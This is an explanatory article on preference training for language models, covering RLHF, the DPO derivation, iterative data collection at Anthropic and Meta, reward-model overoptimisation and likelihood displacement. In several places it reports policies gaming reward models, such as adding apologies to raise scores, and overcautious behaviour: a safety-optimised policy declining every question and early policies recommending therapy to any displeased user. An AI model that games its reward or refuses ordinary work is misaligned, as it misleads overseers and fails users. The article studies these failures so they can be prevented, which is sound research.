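# Iterative preference collection and retraining, and managing preference data under DPO

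## Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between answers. The model answers the same prompt twice, a person or another model marks the better answer, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise but struggle to specify, such as tact or a sensible level of detail. It normally follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes preference training as the stage that mostly shapes style, and discusses it alongside a newer stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

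There are two main ways to train a language model on comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then trains the language model to score well with it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), showed how to skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. DPO uses the same data, assumption about how people choose and mathematical objective as RLHF, so RLHF is a good place to start even for readers who only plan to use DPO.

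### The loop

The field calls the language model in training the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Formally, a policy π assigns a probability π(y | x) to every response y that could follow a prompt x. One full cycle of collecting data and training on it is a *round*, and it goes like this:

1. Choose the prompts, ideally ones that resemble what users will ask.
2. Sample two or more responses to each prompt, normally from the current policy.
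3. Have an annotator compare them. The annotator may be a person, a reward model, a language model acting as judge, or an automatic checker.
4. Train the policy on the comparisons, with or without a reward model in between.
5. Evaluate the new policy. The usual measure is a win rate: how often human raters or a judge model prefer its responses to those of some fixed opponent.
6. Go back to the first step with the new policy.

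The labelling step produces *preference pairs*, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. All the pairs from one round form that round's batch. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests a polite apology with a reason and a new deadline. The rejected response advises the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors have to live with it.

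Many projects stop after the evaluation. Anthropic and Meta ran early versions of the repeated loop with reward models, but the standard DPO recipe goes through the steps once, often on pairs that someone else collected. According to Lambert, a strong language model now rates other models' outputs in most popular DPO datasets.

### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair records which response won, and nothing about the size of the win. To turn such records into something a network can optimise, both methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the probability of an annotator preferring response a to response b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

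$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula above by treating the annotator as a noisy judge. Each time annotators view a response, they perceive its true reward plus a random error, and they pick the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the formula follows exactly. Under this model, annotators disagree most when the two responses have similar true rewards. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern in their human study of forum-post summaries. Raters agreed with each other 65% of the time when the summaries came from two closely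 matched systems, and 87% of the time when one system was clearly worse.

The assumption is still strong. A single score per response can't represent circular preferences (a over b, b over c, c over a), and it treats all annotators as sharing one scale. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that training on labels pooled this way skews a model towards the majority's taste.

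The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt therefore leaves every predicted preference unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt.

A reward model puts the formula to use. It is usually a copy of a language model with one small extra layer, which outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Writing y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, the training loss for a pair is

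$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. It is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. Lambert notes that developers commonly make only one pass over the data because reward models overfit easily.

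### The objective

Training a policy to get the highest possible score from a reward model tends to go badly. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) observes that a policy that maximises a reward for safety may learn to decline every question. A reward model is also accurate only for text reasonably close to its training data, so an unconstrained policy will learn to produce strange responses that score well by mistake.

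RLHF therefore includes a leash. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, the *reference model* π_ref, and penalise the policy for departing from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The objective is the expected reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model would rarely give. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model it started from, while a small β lets the reward dominate.

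RLHF optimises this objective by trial and error. The policy repeatedly generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) nudges the policy towards those that scored well. This works, but it requires generating text throughout training and holding several large networks in memory at once.

### Deriving DPO

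DPO starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution on paper. Take one prompt. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, the whole objective is a single average of r − β log(π / π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

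Now define a new distribution, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that everything sums to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

Substituting π* into the minimisation leaves KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the optimal policy. It reweights the reference model's probabilities in favour of responses with higher reward. With β = 0.1, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e (about 2.7) times what it was under the reference model.

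Unfortunately nobody can compute π* directly. The normalising term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which for a language model is hopeless. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by running the equation backwards. Write h_π(y) for the log-ratio log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which measures how much more probable a policy π makes a response than the reference model does. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward then gives:

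$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Every reward function now has an expression in terms of its own optimal policy. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, which needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\, h_{\pi^*}(y_c) - \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(y_r)\big)$$

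What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can report. Replace the unknown π* with the policy in training, take the negative logarithm as before, and the result is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\, h_{\pi}(y_c) - \beta\, h_{\pi}(y_r)\big)$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with β log(π / π_ref) in place of the reward. DPO has no separate reward model, but the policy and the reference model together define an implicit reward for any response. This substitution does not restrict which preferences the method can express. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for every reward function, some policy represents it this way, up to a constant for each prompt, and these constants do not affect preferences or the optimal policy.

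### One pair, with numbers

Suppose β = 0.1, the default in the original experiments, and consider a preference pair partway through training. The chosen response has a log-ratio to the reference model of +2, so its probability is about 7.4 times what it was originally. The rejected response has a log-ratio of −3, so its probability has dropped to about a twentieth of its original value. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and the margin between them is 0.5. The modelled probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47.

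Before training, the policy and the reference model were the same, so both log-ratios were zero, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69. Because β is small, large shifts in the policy have changed the modelled preference only fairly modestly. At β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5, a probability of 0.92 and a loss of 0.08.

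Each gradient step on the loss pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a weight of β × σ(−margin). For this pair, the weight has fallen from 0.05 at the start to 0.038, and it keeps shrinking as the margin grows. The pairs that the policy still orders incorrectly therefore have the most influence on training.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected log-ratios, so values of −1 and −6 give exactly the same loss as +2 and −3. Lambert reports that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, with the rejected one falling faster.

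In the first DPO experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 57% for PPO's. In most later comparisons, reinforcement learning has done slightly better. Developers have kept using DPO because it is much simpler to run. It trains on a stored file of preference pairs and doesn't need to generate text during training.

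### Offline and online, off-policy and on-policy

Preference datasets differ in when the data was collected and which model produced the responses. Training on a dataset fixed in advance is *offline*, and training on data gathered as the policy changes is *online*. Responses from the current policy are *on-policy* data, and responses from an older version or a different model are *off-policy*. People often use "online" and "on-policy" interchangeably, but *BPO* (2024), a paper on online variants of DPO, treats on-policy training as a special case of online training.

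| Set-up | Timing | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a public dataset | Offline | Other models: off-policy throughout |
| DPO on pairs from the starting policy | Offline | On-policy for the first update, then less and less so |
| Iterative DPO | Online, one batch per round | On-policy at the start of each round, drifting until the next |
| Iterative DPO that also reuses old pairs | Online | A mixture |
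| New responses for every update | Online | On-policy |

The original DPO recipe, which is to sample pairs from the reference model, label them and train on them, belongs in the second row. But the original experiments mostly belong in the first. The summarisation pairs came from a different, similarly trained model, and the dialogue pairs came from a large model whose identity was unknown. To narrow the gap for dialogue, the researchers fine-tuned their own model on the chosen responses and used the result as the reference. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, describe ordinary DPO data as both offline and off-policy, and think this risks distribution shift, a mismatch between the stored responses and those the policy now gives.

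RLHF with a fixed reward model is harder to classify as online or offline, because the policy generates new responses during training but no new human judgements are collected. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) counts it as online, but acknowledges that other researchers call it offline on the grounds that a frozen reward model can't substitute for the people whose judgements it models. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reserves "online RLHF" for cases where new preference data can come in. When a paper reports a gain from online training, it is therefore worth checking whether the responses, the labels or both were new.

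Iterative DPO alternates between collecting preference pairs from the latest policy and retraining. In the version that Kim and colleagues analyse, each round samples two responses per prompt from the current policy, obtains labels and minimises the ordinary DPO loss on that batch alone. They call such methods only partially online because data arrives in batches. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) uses the term "batched on-policy" for this middle ground between a fixed dataset and continuous sampling. Training within a round is offline DPO, so how close a method is to fully on-policy depends on how much it trains between samplings. The range runs from a single round, which is the original DPO recipe, to a new batch for every update, which is fully on-policy. Practical versions tend to use batches the size of a whole dataset, sometimes with several passes over each, so the policy can change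 a lot before the next sampling.

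## How the loop runs with a separate reward model

Developers first encountered the problem of a drifting policy in RLHF. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, a reward model trained only once soon has to score text unlike anything in its training data. The remedy is to repeat the loop, collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLHF an ongoing process rather than a one-time algorithm.

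### Why a reward model goes out of date

A starting policy produces few excellent responses, so the reward model's training data has many comparisons between poor and passable answers but hardly any between good and very good ones. Training the policy to score highly then pushes it towards the answers the reward model has the least data on.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured the effect at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They calculated the reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the response that the annotator chose. When they looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell, and it fell further as they raised the threshold. Scarce data is only part of the explanation. Sophisticated answers may be harder to tell apart even with more data, and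 two responses that both score highly tend to have similar scores, which makes them harder to rank.

A wrong score does little harm if the policy never produces the response that receives it, but reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses whether or not the scores are right. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) includes a case study of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, so a policy could raise its score by adding them. Researchers use the term overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or declines. The KL penalty slows this down by keeping the policy near familiar text, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

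To collect data on harmful behaviour, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and then pick the *more harmful* of two responses. The resulting pairs contained many examples of what to avoid but few skilful replies to dangerous requests. Early policies trained on these pairs reached the upper tail of the harmlessness scores, and many recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

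Anyone who watches only the training run will see the score rise and miss the problem. Bai and colleagues therefore split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised policies against one while checking them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher average scores than the independent one. Reward models built from the same kind of data can share mistakes, so this check may well miss some of the overoptimisation.

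Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a much larger first dataset would not, in general, solve the problem. A reward model can't match human preferences perfectly everywhere, so training fits it as closely as possible to the preferences on the responses in the dataset. If those responses all come from the starting policy, the model is fitted to that policy, and adding more pairs from the same source doesn't change this.

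Their own fix needs no new labels. It weights each stored pair by how much more likely the current policy is to produce the two responses than the starting policy was, and retrains the reward model with those weights:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{current}}(y_c\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{current}}(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_c\mid x)\;\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the method raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, with a larger reward model as judge. The weights account for only part of this gain, because the researchers also moved the KL penalty's reference model forward to the latest policy at each stage. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. To keep training stable, the researchers had also flattened the weights by raising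 them to the power of 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times more likely would count at most about 1.4% more. Reweighting can only emphasise what the old data already contains, so if the dataset has few excellent responses, someone has to generate and label more.

### Anthropic's weekly loop

Bai and colleagues did exactly that, under the name "iterated online RLHF". Their crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and chose between two responses at each turn. The loop went as follows:

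1. Train the best policies possible with the current reward model, and deploy them to the crowdworkers. These policies have learned to score highly, so their responses should fall in the range where comparisons are scarce.
2. Collect comparisons between those responses.
3. Mix the new comparisons with all the existing ones.
4. Train new reward models on the mixture.
5. Train new policies against the new reward models, beginning again from the original starting model, and return to the first step.

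The team acknowledges that "online" is a little loose here, because each round produces a new model instead of continuing to update the old one.

Anthropic had two sets of helpfulness data before the loop began. The base set held 44,000 comparisons of responses from the starting model. The second set held 52,000 comparisons from rejection sampling, in which the starting model wrote several responses to each message (usually 16) and an early reward model picked the best to show to the crowdworker. The online loop added 22,000 comparisons over about five weeks, with new policies roughly every week.

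Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of responses a policy gives, but preference collection needs varied responses to compare. Anthropic partly addressed this by deploying several snapshots at once, taken from different points in a training run and from different rounds. This also let the team see which snapshots the crowdworkers preferred.

The final reward model, trained on all the data, agreed with annotators on 74% of held-out pairs from the base set, 70% from rejection sampling and 67% from the online policies. It gave higher scores to the responses in each successive set, and people's choices were harder to predict when the responses were better. The drop in agreement doesn't show the reward model getting worse over time, because all three figures describe the same model.

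Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to the earlier ones, but the comparison was unfair because the online policies had about 20% more data behind them and better training settings. The team therefore ran a controlled test with two reward models, one trained on the 44,000 base comparisons and the other on a mixture of the same total size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixture's reward model.

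For a fixed number of labels, it was better to spread them over successively stronger models than to use them all on the first one. The test doesn't separate the effects of the online rounds and rejection sampling, since the mixture contained both. It also compared only one training run of each kind and covered only helpfulness.

The loop also didn't make the reward model's scores fully trustworthy. During the final online training, the reward model predicted much larger gains than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Part of the gap arose because the predictions used held-out prompts in which other models had written the earlier turns, while crowdworkers talked to the new policies from the start.

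### Llama 2's five versions

Meta ran a similar loop on a much larger scale for its Llama 2 chat models. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1.4 million human comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. As the batches arrived, the team trained better reward models and used them to produce five successive versions of the policy, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5.

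The team considered it important to gather new comparisons with the latest models before starting each new version, because a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly if it isn't trained on the new policy's responses. Each annotator wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two model variants, which the team sampled with different amounts of randomness to increase variety. The next annotation round also included responses from both the old and the new version, so the team could use the same labels to update the reward model and to check whether the new version had got worse.

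For the earlier versions, Meta used a simpler method than PPO. The latest policy wrote several responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the team fine-tuned on the highest-scoring ones. Later they added PPO after this fine-tuning. As at Anthropic, each version started from the same base model. However, early versions trained only on the highest-scoring responses from the version just before, and the third version lost some skills as a result.

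As the policies improved, annotators found it harder to choose. The share of pairs they rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the batches, while strong preferences became less common. Near-ties are of little use for training or testing a reward model. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched annotators' choices on 80.7% of pairs rated "significantly better" but only 54.7% of those rated "negligibly better", where guessing would give 50%. A late-round comparison is therefore likely to carry less information than an early one, even though it concerns the responses that matter most by then.

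From the third version onwards, the model beat the ChatGPT of the time on both helpfulness and safety according to Meta's own reward models. The lead was smaller with GPT-4 as judge, but the latest version still had a win rate above 60%. Touvron and colleagues also compared their reward models' scores with those of a separate reward model trained on public data. They saw no sign of divergence, and suggest that the repeated updates may have helped. Because the amount of data, the reward models and the training method all changed between versions, the Llama 2 results can't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the comparisons up to date.

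### What to carry from one round to the next

Each time the loop repeats, developers have to decide what to do with the old comparisons, reward models and policy. Anthropic kept all the comparisons and restarted the policy. The formal account of online RLHF in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also refits the reward model to every comparison collected so far. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested these choices against the alternatives.

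To make so many complete runs practical, the researchers used small models and replaced human annotators with a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained in advance. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward model had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the large model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new small reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. Because the simulated annotator could score any response, the researchers could track the "true" reward throughout training and see exactly where it diverged from the small reward model's score.

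After a single round, the policy's true reward collapsed once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200, and eventually fell below zero. Four rounds prevented this collapse under all three ways of handling the comparisons, provided that the policy restarted from the fine-tuned model each time:

| Training data for the new reward model | Comparisons in round four | True reward after four rounds |
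|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Well above a single round |
| Equal-sized sample from all rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better than latest only |
| All rounds concatenated | 4,000 | Best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |

The result is harder to interpret because, as the middle column shows, the winning method had four times as much data as the others by the fourth round. Wolf and colleagues themselves connect its success to earlier evidence that larger datasets reduce overoptimisation. At equal size, mixing in old comparisons made only a small difference. This fits reasonably well with Anthropic's controlled test, in which a mixture of old and new data beat the same amount of old data alone. New comparisons matter a good deal, and old ones are worth keeping mainly because they are extra data that is already paid for. The drawback is that the reward model takes longer to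 train with every round.

Old comparisons may also protect the reward model from forgetting. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) tested a loop that retrains the reward model on both pairs from the first round and comparisons between the updated policy and its predecessor. When the reward model was retrained on only the comparisons between policies, it became slightly worse, and the policy declined less. The paper suggests that the early pairs preserve what the reward model had already learned, while the newer comparisons help it keep up with changes in the policy.

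Where the policy restarted had a larger effect. Going back to the fine-tuned model in every round was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised in the second round and never recovered, and their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Long training had reduced the variety of their responses, so even a better reward model could do little to improve them. Starting each round part of the way back towards the previous starting point improved results steadily, but they didn't catch up with those from a full restart. The runs that had overoptimised most badly didn't recover with this method either.

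Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods did much better than using the newest model. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did almost as well by the fourth round as concatenating the data.

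Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth whatever the researchers did. It would be unwise to treat three rounds as a general rule, because the policies were tiny even by 2025 standards and each round added only 1,000 comparisons, fewer than a fifth of Meta's smallest batch. The simulated annotator also applied one fixed scoring function throughout, whereas real annotators disagree, tire and change their minds about what a good answer looks like as models improve. The ranking of methods can also shift with scale, as it did with the larger reward models. It seems safer to rely on the direction of these effects than on their size.

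### When retraining reinforces a mistake

Wolf and colleagues found that the reward model moved closer to the simulated annotator with each round, but this isn't guaranteed. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that the policy's responses determine what the next reward model learns from. Standard training doesn't account for this and treats the current reward model as fixed. If the policy finds a type of response that the reward model overrates, the next round's data will be full of such responses. The new labels can correct a capable reward model, but one that is too simple to represent the true preferences may keep making the error, and the policy will keep exploiting it.

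An experiment on an artificial task with a known best answer showed this. The reward model was a small neural network trained on only the 50 most recent samples. The policy first moved towards the best answer and then drifted away. Giving the reward model more capacity helped substantially.

They also proposed a correction, which adjusts a response's score according to how retraining has just changed it. If the score has dropped, the correction lowers it further. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter language model, 374 of the 817 comparisons were ties, and the corrected policy won 54.6% of the rest. Retraining could change only the reward model's final layer, so the test provides little evidence about how often large, fully trained reward models fail in this way. Still, it gives developers a reason to check each new reward model against human judgements before relying on another round to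 fix the previous round's errors.

### The reward model as a store of past preferences

A reward model is well suited to repeated rounds of collection and retraining because it makes old comparisons useful for scoring new responses. Suppose an annotator in the first round prefers a polite email to a curt one. The policy may never write either email again, but the comparison helps train the reward model to favor politeness, which affects how it scores the policy's emails in the fifth round.

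A separate reward model allows training on prompts for which people haven't compared responses. Anthropic's base and rejection-sampling sets contained about 140,000 comparisons, including those on harmlessness. Its reinforcement learning used 137,000 prompts from that data and another 369,000 written by a language model. The additional prompts had no human comparisons, but the reward model could still score the policy's responses to them.

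The comparisons can also be between responses the policy didn't write. Meta began with public preference datasets, made up mostly of responses from other models and people, and kept them in the training mixture after collecting its own data. Touvron and colleagues saw no harm from this and thought the variety might make the reward model harder to exploit.

Because preferences are kept outside the policy, developers can also discard a policy that overoptimises, return to the fine-tuned model and train against a better reward model. They lose the computing time but none of the human judgements. They still need new labels, since the reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, but each new batch only has to correct and extend what the reward model has already learned.

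## Why fixed pairs fall behind the policy under DPO

Standard DPO has no reward model to score new responses based on old comparisons, and it computes its loss only on the responses in the stored preference pairs. Training still changes the probability of every response the policy could give, including those no annotator has compared. As the policy changes, the stored pairs provide less information about the responses it produces.

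DPO's implicit reward can score any response, but it isn't an independent check on quality because it is computed from the policy itself. It rises whenever training makes a response more probable, whether or not the response is good.

### One pair, three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The dataset contains one pair, in which an annotator preferred A to B. The table compares two policies that training might produce, with β = 0.1:

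| | A | B | C | DPO loss on the pair | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| A-heavy policy | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.547 | 0.43 |
| C-heavy policy | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.547 | 1.14 |

Both policies make A 30 times as probable as B, up from 1.25 times under the reference model. The DPO loss depends only on how this ratio has changed, so it is the same for both. Yet the C-heavy policy gives C, the unlabelled response, more than two-thirds of the time and gives A less often than the reference model did.

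If each response had a separate parameter, gradient descent on this pair would raise A's, lower B's and leave C's unchanged. By the time A was 30 times as probable as B, the three probabilities would be about 0.93, 0.03 and 0.04, which is close to the A-heavy policy. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its responses. An update that raises A and lowers B also moves C, in a direction that depends on how the network represents the three responses, and the loss does not correct C if it moves the wrong way.

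*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives a starker example, in which the reference model splits its probability equally between two responses and gives a third none. A policy that produces the unlabelled third response 90% of the time can still minimise the DPO loss. RLHF can't arrive at this policy, because its optimal policy rescales the reference model's probabilities, which leaves the third response at zero.

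The proof relies on C starting with zero probability, which real language models don't assign. When C starts at 0.1, RLHF could also end up with the C-heavy policy, which would be optimal for a reward model that scored A 0.32 above B and mistakenly scored C 0.24 above A. Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning generates C, scores it and applies the KL penalty to it, so developers have a chance to notice the mistaken score. Xu and colleagues also ran a test with eight prompts and eight possible responses, in which the reward model and DPO both overrated some unlabelled responses. DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's KL penalty kept such responses improbable.

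Now suppose developers sample two responses from the C-heavy policy that training has produced. They will get one A and one C about 41% of the time. They will get one A and one B only 0.6% of the time, compared with 40% under the reference model. The original comparison is now a stale pair, meaning the current policy would rarely produce both responses together.

If an annotator compares A with C and prefers A, the loss on the new pair is 0.65 for the A-heavy policy and 0.82 for the C-heavy one, which breaks the tie. If the annotator prefers C, the losses are 0.74 and 0.58, respectively. A single label is noisy, but many labels would show how much more probable A should be than C. The ratio of A's probability to C's, together with the ratio of A's to B's, would determine all three probabilities, since they sum to one.

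*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that a DPO step raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning is higher than the current policy implies. The C-heavy policy implies that A beats C 44% of the time. If annotators choose A more often than that, training on fresh pairs will raise A's probability and lower C's.

### How chosen responses lose probability

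In the example, A appears in the dataset only as a winner, but its probability has dropped from 0.5 to 0.3 under the C-heavy policy. In real training, too, the average log-probability of the chosen responses often falls along with the loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability has to go to other responses. The displacement is benign, in their terms, if those responses are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

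"Unintentional Unalignment" (Razin et al., 2024) shows that DPO can make the preferred response less likely and shift probability to responses with either a similar or an opposite meaning. Its simplest experiments show both effects with a single prompt and one-word answers. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". Training the smaller OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and made forms of "Yes" more likely. In a more realistic test, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%.

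The main cause they identify is similarity between the two responses in a pair. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, which are the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A DPO step moves the parameters along g_c − g_r, so the chosen response's log-probability changes roughly in proportion to

$$\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r$$

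If the responses are alike, their gradients point in similar directions, so pushing down the rejected response's probability also pushes down the chosen one's. The chosen response's probability falls overall whenever the second term is larger than the first. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score of the same form, using the network's internal representations instead of gradients, and it identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement.

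Near-identical pairs are easy to find in public data. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied UltraFeedback, a popular dataset in which GPT-4 chose between different models' answers. In one of its pairs, the chosen and rejected responses are both "Female." For 71.4% of the test pairs, the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses pointed in broadly the same direction. Chosen responses also lost probability on test data, which the policy hadn't trained on. The researchers reduced the problem by multiplying the rejected response's implicit reward by a number slightly below one, but this also shrank the margin between chosen and rejected responses.

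*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that probability lost by the labelled responses can move to unlabelled ones, particularly those that were already probable. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that training can keep reducing the loss by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen response.

More passes over the same pairs can make the policy worse. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a fixed set of summary comparisons with a very small β of 0.01. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. The policy's win rate against the starting model fell from 51.8% after one pass to 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. A modified loss kept the win rate close to 51% throughout,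 only slightly better than the starting model.

A falling probability isn't always a bad sign. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that if a dataset contains only mediocre responses, a good policy should give all of them less often. Training on the difference between a poor response and a mediocre one may help the policy generalise to better responses that nobody has labelled. But this depends on the network relating responses to each other in a useful way. If it doesn't, training may make bad responses more likely. The loss doesn't show which has happened, so developers have to sample from the policy and judge the responses.

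New pairs alone don't prevent displacement, since Razin and colleagues' analysis and experiments also covered on-policy pairs. But sampling again in the next round gives annotators a chance to see the responses that gained probability.

### Why the KL penalty has a weak hold

DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty that would easily distinguish the two policies in the example, because the C-heavy policy is more than twice as far from the reference model. The derivation treats this penalty exactly, but training on a finite dataset includes it only through the log-ratios of the stored responses.

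Pipano and colleagues prove that the same DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The best policy for this objective gives each response in the dataset at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. A dataset typically has two responses per prompt, so such a response almost always exists. The result describes ideal solutions, and real training may stop well before reaching one. Still, minimising the DPO loss on a finite dataset does not guarantee that a policy solves the original objective.

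Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show how the restraint weakens during training. Their argument goes as follows:

1. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the difference between the chosen and rejected log-ratios is zero.
2. Near that point, the DPO loss is approximately a constant, plus a term that rewards a larger difference, plus a term that penalises its square.
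3. If the responses come from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term matches the gradient of the KL penalty, up to a constant factor.
4. Stored responses from the reference model meet this condition only at the start. Once the policy has moved, the squared term mostly restrains responses typical of the reference model, and part of it pushes down the chosen and rejected responses together.

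They checked this in an example with four possible responses. The two gradients agreed well when β was large, but when β was small they agreed poorly and sometimes pointed in partly opposite directions.

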